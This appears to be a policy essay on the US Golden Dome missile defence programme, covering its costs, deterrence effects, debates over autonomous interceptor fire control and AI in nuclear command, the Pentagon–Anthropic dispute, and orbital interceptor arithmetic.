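President Donald Trump ordered the programme on 27 January 2025 under the name "Iron Dome for America". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025), homeland missile defence policy had until then covered only threats from "rogue" nations and accidental or unauthorised launches, and Trump's order added attacks by major powers.

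Under the order, as the Atlantic Council quotes it, the United States is to defend its people against "any foreign aerial attack" and also guarantee its "secure second-strike capability". A country that could stop any attack would have much less need of a second strike.

In May 2025 Trump promised the more ambitious version, with interceptors launched from satellites and protection "close to 100%" within three years for $175 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*.

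Guetlein described a more modest first stage on 17 September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), his priority is to defend against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the people who make strategic decisions. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect and improve the military's existing systems. The second, due by 2035, would add lasers or other directed-energy weapons, quantum technology, and new sensors and communications.

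Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 system could be little more than the existing long-range interceptors in Alaska with some changes, shorter-range Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for the Washington area and the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. That would be a limited defence even if everything goes to plan.

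Guetlein said in September that the first Golden Dome site was operational and that the programme had tested its command-and-control system twice with good results, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. The Pentagon has released few details of those tests, so outsiders cannot tell how difficult they were.

Supporters have some reason to expect better results than SDI achieved. The Atlantic Council points to much cheaper space launches and to advances in manufacturing, sensors, communications, computing and artificial intelligence. Trachtenberg wants to use this technology to attack missiles from orbit during the boost phase.

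The Space Force is trying to develop such interceptors through a prize contest. It chose 12 companies and expects to pay up to $3.2 billion. For the first milestone, the companies tested parts such as engines and software on the ground. The Arms Control Association reports that flight tests will begin in 2027, when teams must send an interceptor to a chosen location in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. In the final test, in 2029, teams must find and destroy a missile in flight. ExecutiveGov reports that the government could start buying the winning systems in 2030. On this timetable, the 2028 stage will not include a working fleet of interceptors in orbit.

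In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the ground tests. But on 30 November Bloomberg reported that officials had removed several companies from parts of the contest for doing poorly at the first milestone. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, SpaceX was dropped from the group writing software to control the armed satellites, though it is still competing to build hardware. A contest like this is meant to remove weak competitors, so the cuts do not show that the technology is failing.

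### The money after September 2026

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replies that the office did not estimate the cost of the system he is building.

Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through another reconciliation bill and only $398 million through the regular budget. Congress has not passed either. In August Guetlein warned that if lawmakers didn't provide the money, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding" (Defense Daily, *Without Reconciliation, 'There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding'*, 2026).

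His deputy, Marcia Holmes, sounded much calmer in mid-November. She said the programme was "not concerned" about working under a temporary budget because it had already committed all its money to contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). In the same week, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget for Golden Dome. They supported the programme but thought relying on one-off money threatened its success. They also asked for an independent cost estimate.

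On 23 November the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next temporary budget. The current one expires on 11 December. The White House warned that without the money the programme would be "unable to continue production" (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*). This warning is hard to reconcile with Holmes's confidence.

The politics may soon get harder. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have already expressed doubts about the system's cost and necessity, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with space-based interceptors unless their price is acceptable.

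### Would a defence make war more likely?

Critics fear that a shield would encourage its owner to strike first and its rivals to build more weapons. Trachtenberg calls this outdated Cold War thinking. He argues that Russia and China want to displace the United States as the leading power, and that they will expand their arsenals whether or not the United States limits its defences.

China's recent behaviour partly supports him. Peters quotes Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to above 600 in 2024. During those years the United States kept the same 44 long-range interceptors. American restraint did not prevent the buildup, but China might have built even faster if it had faced a large missile defence.

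Supporters can also say that a limited defence leaves a rival's deterrent intact, but this depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. The same defence could look limited to Russia and almost complete to China. If every interceptor worked and each missile carried one warhead, Peters's defence against 100 missiles could stop 100 warheads. An American first strike that destroyed 85 percent of China's 600 warheads would leave 90, and the defence could stop all of them. If China had 1,000 warheads, as the Pentagon expects by 2030, at least 50 would get through after an equally effective strike. Russia, with 1,550, could still land more than 130.

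It is also hard to create doubt only in an aggressor's mind. Guetlein keeps the design secret so that adversaries cannot prepare for it. But a Chinese planner who doesn't know how good the shield is may doubt China's ability to retaliate as well as its ability to attack.

The Atlantic Council's list of Golden Dome's components also includes cyber and electronic weapons that could stop missiles before launch. These might save many lives if an attack were coming, but a rival would see them as a way to weaken its forces before the shield intercepted its remaining missiles.

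### Reagan's offer and the years of transition

In his 1983 speech, Reagan acknowledged that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression. He later offered to share SDI technology with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share its milking machines.

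The idea had more merit than Gorbachev's joke suggests. In a simple example, two countries have 1,500 warheads each, and a shield can stop 750. If all 1,500 of an attacker's warheads arrive, they destroy 85 percent of the victim's force, and if fewer arrive, they destroy proportionally less.

| | Warheads landing on the victim | Warheads landing on the attacker in return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country has a shield | 1,500 | 225 |
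| Only the attacker has a shield | 1,500 | 0 |
| Both have shields | 750 | about 112 |
| Both have shields, but the attacker first disables the victim's | 1,500 | 0 |

When both countries have shields, the victim's shield protects some of its missiles as well as its people. Enough missiles survive to get about 112 warheads past the attacker's shield, so an attack is still suicidal. Both countries also suffer less if war comes. If both shields improved together until they could stop every warhead, neither country would need to threaten the other.

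But the attacker escapes retaliation completely if it alone has a shield, or if it can disable the victim's. Sharing would therefore have had to keep the two countries' defences roughly equal throughout, and both shields would have had to pass Nitze's survival test. The United States would probably have had to give the Soviet Union working equipment, which it could have studied for weaknesses. Few governments would do that, and the Soviets would have had to trust later presidents to honour Reagan's promise.

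Nitze admitted that the transition could be tricky and wanted to manage it jointly with the Soviets, alongside cuts in offensive weapons. Trachtenberg offers no comparable plan. He calls it a trap to hope that limits on American defences would persuade Russia or China to accept further arms reductions. If Golden Dome keeps to its schedule, Russia and China will watch an American shield grow for the seven years between its two stages without knowing how large it will become.

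## Three views of what machines may decide

Some people think machines must decide when to fire missile-defence interceptors, because humans are too slow. Others would also let a machine order nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. A third group wants people to make every decision about using nuclear weapons, with AI helping them. The third view contradicts the second but is compatible with the first, since shooting down a warhead is very different from launching one. Many American officials seem to hold both the first and third views.

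### Too fast for people

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, holds the first view without reservation. She argues that defending the country against massed missile attacks requires command systems that make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar case on a podcast in March 2026. He imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which is fast and can manoeuvre. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said a human operator might not be able to make out the target. He thought letting a machine fire would be low-risk, because it would be intercepting an incoming weapon in space.

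Lamb allows 75 seconds for detecting and identifying a Yars missile, which would leave a person at most 30 seconds to approve a boost-phase shot. A faster decision lets each interceptor cover a larger area, so the defender needs fewer of them in orbit.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the flight. A ballistic missile from China takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so 90 seconds is a realistic limit only if the defence depends on intercepting the missile during its boost phase or detects it very late. If one warhead is coasting through space, an officer has time to study the data and call someone.

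But an officer could not do that for every warhead in a large attack. If 1,550 warheads were in space for 20 minutes, a person approving shots one at a time would have less than a second for each. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an attendee at a Pentagon briefing for companies, who described both a "quantity challenge" and a "time challenge". Planners who used to think about a handful of missiles from North Korea or Iran now have to think about hundreds from Russia or China.

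One reply is that people can supervise a defence without approving each shot. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told a conference in August 2025 that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control. The software would recommend which interceptors to use, and two people could do work that now takes a dozen.

Supervisors can also make some decisions in advance. A commander could tell the system which launch areas to watch, and let it fire automatically only once a crisis had begun. People would then make the important judgement hours before the attack, when they had time to think. This doesn't work well against a surprise attack, because a boost-phase defence would have to be ready to fire automatically every day, including days when China launches satellites. A supervisor might have only a few seconds to notice that the system was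 about to shoot at the wrong rocket.

Michael's claim that the risk is low is therefore plausible during an actual attack, but doubtful in a tense week with no attack, when destroying a Chinese space rocket could look like the start of a war.

The people building Golden Dome also want to use AI to speed up decision-making, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The slides at the 2025 briefing mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials gave no details of what it would do, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan is closer to Porter's machine or to Wald's two supervisors.

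### What the American rules allow

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon. It doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

Michael Horowitz (2025) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. Horowitz co-wrote the 2019 study of automation in nuclear forces and oversaw the Pentagon's policy on AI weapons during the Biden administration.

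Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple gun that automatically shoots at anything flying fast towards a ship would therefore qualify, and navies have used guns like that for decades.

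New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this requirement if an operator supervises them, they attack objects and not people, and they provide "local defense" against very fast or very large attacks. These weapons can protect bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people on board. The weapon doesn't have to be at the base it protects.

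An automatic Patriot battery guarding an airfield easily fits this exception, but it is less clear whether interceptors in orbit would. A ballistic missile is an object and the attack would be fast, but defending a continent is hard to describe as local. If the exception doesn't apply, the Pentagon could still build the system after the two senior reviews. Porter's version has a further problem, because the exception requires a supervising operator.

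The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A system that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must stop or get more input from an operator. This rule is sensible for a drone that has lost its target, but a boost-phase interceptor would probably miss if it had to wait for an operator.

Battle management complicates the rules further, because in Golden Dome, software on the ground or in other satellites, rather than the interceptor itself, might choose the target and give the order to shoot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile, and that the Pentagon should make clear that it also covers the software commanding them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends smaller changes,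 but also criticizes the use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as if they meant the same thing.

The rules may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also told the military to adopt AI faster, but to ensure that its AI systems are controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

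### The Pentagon, Anthropic and a hypothetical missile

The speed argument also played a part in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it began insisting on having Claude for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

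A machine that shoots down missiles by itself is arguably an autonomous weapon. Michael therefore asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its AI could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

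A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In this version, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January. The official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work things out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic said the story was "patently false" and that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed the military to use Claude for missile defence. On 24 February, Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

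Only the people in the meeting know exactly what Amodei said, but Michael's own account supports Anthropic on an important point. He said on the podcast that the company offered an exception when he raised the Chinese missile, and another when he then raised a swarm of drones. Michael objected to having exceptions at all, because he couldn't predict everything the military might want to do with AI over the next 20 years.

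Both sides seem to have accepted that Claude could help stop a missile. They disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to limit how the military uses its product. Michael wanted a partner that would not lose its nerve "in the middle". Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable to control robotic weapons without endangering troops and civilians.

Amodei's position is less contradictory than it may look, because an unreliable drone might kill the wrong people, while an unreliable interceptor would usually fail to stop a warhead that would have landed anyway. But this reasoning is strongest when an attack has clearly begun, and a system that fires within 75 seconds has to determine whether one has begun without a human's judgment.

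Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In March, Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which prevented defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the designation as a tool meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in his memorandum. He told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change one without the government's approval.

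Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought its motives did not matter under that law.

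Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the government. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

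None of these rulings settles whether a machine should fire interceptors. The legal publication Lawfare argued in February that Congress should set military AI policy, instead of a defence secretary and a company boss haggling over it. A Senate committee has since approved some rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### A machine that strikes back

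The second view starts from the fear of decapitation, since missiles that survive a first strike are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. If a machine could give the order, killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation.

The Soviet Union built the most famous system of this kind, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Westerners often call it the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman told its history in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*.

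In these accounts, Soviet commanders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis, giving conditional permission for a launch. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, shaking ground and radiation, and for contact with the military high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker.

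Those officers could then fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly across the Soviet Union, sending launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States kept similar rockets until 1991, but American commanders had to decide to use them.

It is uncertain how much Perimeter could do without people. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but that the leadership rejected it and kept the officers in the bunker. Other former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts after the Cold War. What the officers could do if they doubted the machine is also unclear. They would have had very little information of their own, and perhaps only minutes to decide whether to help destroy another country.

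Perimeter's present condition is even harder to establish. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. Outsiders don't know how Russia has modernised it, whether it now uses AI, or whether it is switched on in peacetime. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand as a threat during an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025, but he gave no information about how the system works.

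The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which is strange for a deterrent. Yarynich's explanation was that Perimeter could restrain their own leaders. A leader who saw a possible attack on a radar screen could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, the leader might have felt forced to launch on warning.

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, published an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time a president would have to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. Even with better communications, the president could still run out of time. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made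 in advance.

This proposal is riskier than Perimeter because a system meant to respond before incoming missiles land would presumably have to act on sensor warnings, which have been wrong before. Perimeter acts only after it detects nuclear explosions, which are very hard to mistake for anything else. Lowther and McGiffin's system might therefore automate launch on warning, whereas Yarynich thought Perimeter made launch on warning less necessary.

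In a hypothetical case, a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a decapitation attack, and automation halves that chance. Automation then prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average. If the machine starts a nuclear war by mistake more often than that, the country would be safer without it. No testing could establish that a machine was that reliable in real crises.

A country can also protect its ability to retaliate without automating the decision, by moving leaders out of the capital, keeping command aircraft ready, and naming successors. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander still has to establish that this has happened, but can take days to do so while the submarine is at sea. Lowther and McGiffin's argument is more persuasive for a country whose missiles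 and commanders might all be destroyed in the first half hour, and the United States is not in that position.

Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea soon after the article appeared. He strongly favoured military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) adds that a country could alarm its rivals merely by seeming to reduce human oversight of its nuclear weapons. In February 2026, a senior American defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon was not considering any policy that would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

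### What governments have promised

Seven nuclear-armed countries have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, and the wording varies a lot.

| Country | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, "in all cases" |
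| United Kingdom | AI strategy, June 2022 | The country's nuclear weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Joint position with the US, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
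| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

The word "informing" makes the American, British and French promises broader than the Chinese one. China could let an algorithm judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and still say that a person had decided. Under the 2022 joint paper, people must also be involved in the critical steps that inform the decision, which seem to include warning and advice.

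The American wording has changed slightly since 2022. That year the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In the May 2026 report, the promise is a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions "in all cases", with no mention of critical actions. The Trump administration presented this as a reaffirmation, and it may have meant the same thing. Read literally, though, the new wording could allow software to do most of the informing as long as a person was involved somewhere.

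Congress chose a narrower principle in section 1638 of its defence law for fiscal year 2025. It declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Under this principle, a person must act to carry out a launch. That sentence does not cover the information the president receives before deciding.

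Russia's promise may be the most flexible, because human judgement could be decisive overall even if machines performed many of the steps. Pakistan describes human control as a principle that it supports and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse. It has also endorsed a 2024 international document with almost the same wording as the joint Western paper.

Almost all of these promises concern nuclear weapons, so they leave countries free to automate non-nuclear interceptors. The United States can promise a human in the loop for every nuclear launch and still build Porter's fully autonomous defence, because American interceptors destroy warheads by crashing into them. Russia's position is more difficult because Western analysts believe that some of the interceptors around Moscow carry nuclear warheads. If they do, firing one would count as using a nuclear weapon.

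China and Russia have also made broader statements that might cover interceptors of any kind. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for human control over "all relevant weapons systems", and Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that it considers human control over AI weapons an important constraint. Neither country has said whether having a person supervise an automatic defence would count as human control.

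### Undefined promises and unenforced ones

Governments haven't agreed on what the key terms mean. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement that people should keep control, but no clear definition of which actions they must control. One government might take human control to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop. Governments also use "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software, while Americans also include the sensors, facilities and other infrastructure.

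Perimeter shows how much the definition matters. If Hoffman's account is right, officers in a bunker have to launch the radio rockets, so the system has a human in the loop. But a machine decides when to give them that power and supplies most of the information they have. Russia could keep such a system and reasonably claim to be honouring its promise.

In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. That is a fair criticism of the term, which Pakistan uses and many diplomats like, but Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no easier to define.

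Even a precise promise would be hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect whether a computer in a bunker is giving advice or making decisions, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. There are also many systems to check. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, which receive information from many ordinary intelligence systems. A president might rely on AI without knowing it if an analyst several steps earlier had used a language model to write a summary.

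Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had told senators in March that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decisions while keeping it subordinate to people. Officials can therefore truthfully say that no machine will launch missiles while steadily expanding AI's role in the work that leads up to the decision.

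Kimball wants countries to negotiate automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He leaves the technical details to future talks. One version might keep the systems that analyse an attack physically separate from those that transmit launch orders, so that a person would have to relay the decision. This could stop a faulty program from launching anything, but a false warning from it could still convince a frightened president that an attack was coming. Kimball also proposes regular reports on how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. Few governments would let foreigners audit their nuclear command systems, so the reports may be a more realistic place to start.

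Diplomats have had more success getting countries to vote for human control than getting nuclear powers to accept limits. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly supported further talks on lethal autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. In late 2025, more than 100 countries supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions aren't binding. Both countries say they don't want machines to launch their missiles, but their votes suggest that neither wants other countries to help define that commitment.

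The nuclear powers have also avoided the subject in agreements they wrote themselves. An early draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but Shanahan points out that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Trump and Xi

The United States and China have agreed on more in this area than any other pair of rivals, though still not much. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) notes that the official Chinese summary echoed the American one. This was useful because both governments had put the same limited commitment on record. The agreement didn't lead to nuclear arms talks, which China had long resisted.

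Kimball hoped that Donald Trump and Xi would start high-level talks on nuclear risks and AI when they met in Washington in September 2026, but they agreed on more modest steps. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an American interceptor destroyed a Chinese space rocket by mistake, a working military hotline could be more useful than a general statement about human control.

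The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's official account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

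Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 agreement because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, but it is also much less clear. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how much human participation would be enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Firing hundreds of interceptors at what looks like a Chinese attack would surely be a major military action in the ordinary sense. If Trump and Xi meant the phrase that way, the United States has agreed not to build the fully autonomous defence that Porter thinks Golden Dome needs.

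## What it costs to stop a missile

A fully automatic defence would react faster than one that waits for people to decide. Whether this speed would make it affordable depends on how many interceptors it needs and how much an attacker would have to spend to get past them. Both are easier to estimate than most things in nuclear strategy, because much of the calculation is geometry.

### Two shots at each warhead

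Suppose Russia launches 1,500 warheads and the United States fires two interceptors at each. If every interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. On average, 60 warheads would get through. A third interceptor for each warhead would reduce that number to 12. With five per warhead, the average would fall below one, but the United States would have to fire 7,500 interceptors.

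A defence against nuclear weapons has to be about that good to protect people reliably. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the study Lamb chaired, estimates that one warhead exploding over a major city could kill a million people.

As with layered defences, the calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one misses because a valve stuck, the next may well hit, but if it misses because it chased a decoy or has a design flaw they all share, the next will probably miss too.

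Suppose each interceptor still works 80 percent of the time, but half of the failures have a shared cause that defeats every shot at a given warhead. Two shots per warhead then let through about 167 of 1,500 warheads, instead of the 60 that would get through if failures were independent. Five shots let through about 150, and adding more interceptors would not reduce that number. If the shared cause is a software fault that disables the whole system, the average is the same, but there is a 90 percent chance that the defence stops almost every warhead and a 10 percent chance that all 1,500 get through.

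Even 80 percent is generous, because the existing American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The American Physical Society describes these tests as scripted for success. In every successful one, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky, and they have never tested the system against several missiles at once. The Pentagon's own testing office is more positive, concluding that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

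### Most of the interceptors are somewhere else

A boost-phase defence avoids the problem of decoys, but the interceptor has to be close to the launch site. For missiles deep inside Russia or China, that means putting it in orbit. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and can't stay above a missile field, so at any given moment most of the interceptors are out of reach. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach of a launch.

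An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

A reasonable guess is that the missiles in China's new silos burn for 190 seconds. If the release time is 45 seconds, an interceptor has 145 seconds to fly. At 4 kilometres a second it can reach 580 kilometres, so it covers a circle of about 1.06 million square kilometres. China's northernmost silo field is at about 42 degrees north, and satellites that pass over it stay between 42 degrees north and 42 degrees south, a band of about 344 million square kilometres. Dividing the area of the band by the area of the circle gives an absentee ratio of about 326.

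The area of the circle grows with the square of the reach, so doubling the reach cuts the number of satellites needed to a quarter. If better machines cut the release time to 15 seconds, the reach grows to 700 kilometres and the ratio falls by 31 percent, to 224. If China then builds missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, the reach drops to 340 kilometres and the ratio rises to 948, more than four times as high.

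Each second cut from the missile's burn offsets a second saved by the defender, so China could cancel the whole benefit of the faster machines by shortening the burn to 160 seconds. Even with a machine that fired at the instant of launch, the defender would need only 42 percent fewer satellites than with one that took 45 seconds, if the missile still burned for 190 seconds.

These ratios are for a single missile. If China launches 110 missiles together from one silo field, the United States needs about 110 times as many satellites. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), by Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair, uses a similar formula, adjusted for the size of the missile field. The table gives their results for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second.

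| Missiles launched together | Time until it is too late to intercept | Interceptors needed with a 45-second release | With a 15-second release | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 345 seconds | 2,906 | 2,420 | 17% |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles | 190 seconds | 33,007 | 22,985 | 30% |
| 4 hypothetical fast-burning North Korean missiles | 100 seconds | 9,141 | 3,830 | 58% |

Faster machines help most against the fastest missiles, which are also the most expensive to defend against. A defender facing these missiles would have the strongest reason to remove people from the decision, but would still need almost a thousand satellites per missile.

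### What half a minute of thought costs

AI could shorten only part of the release time. The 30 seconds that Lamb allows for detection is roughly the time a solid-fuel missile takes to climb above the clouds, where satellites can see it. Software might calculate the missile's path faster, but it can't shorten the climb. Stein and colleagues therefore say that a 15-second release would require a breakthrough in sensors as well as a highly automated command system.

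AI could save more time by replacing the human decision that follows. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to engage ten of North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 missiles, which burn for about 170 seconds. It would need about 16,000 if the interceptors fired almost automatically, and about 36,000 if the design allowed 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. That difference of 20,000 interceptors is a strong argument for automation, but a system that fires so quickly might hit a harmless rocket.

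The simple formula assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, never miss, and are always as well positioned as the average allows. The American Physical Society allowed for acceleration and required at least one interceptor to be in range at all times. For a single Hwasong-18, with no time allowed for deciding whether to fire, the simple formula gives about 500 satellites and the society's method gives 1,600. Stein and colleagues also provide only one interceptor for each missile, so firing two at each would double their numbers.

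Satellites bunch together near the northern and southern edges of their orbits, so a defender who put those edges just beyond the enemy's missile fields might need only half as many. The American Physical Society doubts that the full reduction is possible in practice, because missiles aimed at different American cities fly over different latitudes.

The defender could also build faster interceptors. Doubling their speed cuts the number needed by about three-quarters, but the extra fuel makes each one much heavier. Stein and colleagues estimate that a satellite with a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 715 kilograms, and a satellite with an 8-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 5,420. Against the Chinese silo field, with a 15-second release, the fleet of faster interceptors would be smaller but would cost $143 billion to put in place, compared with $99 billion for the slower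 one.

### How the attacker can respond

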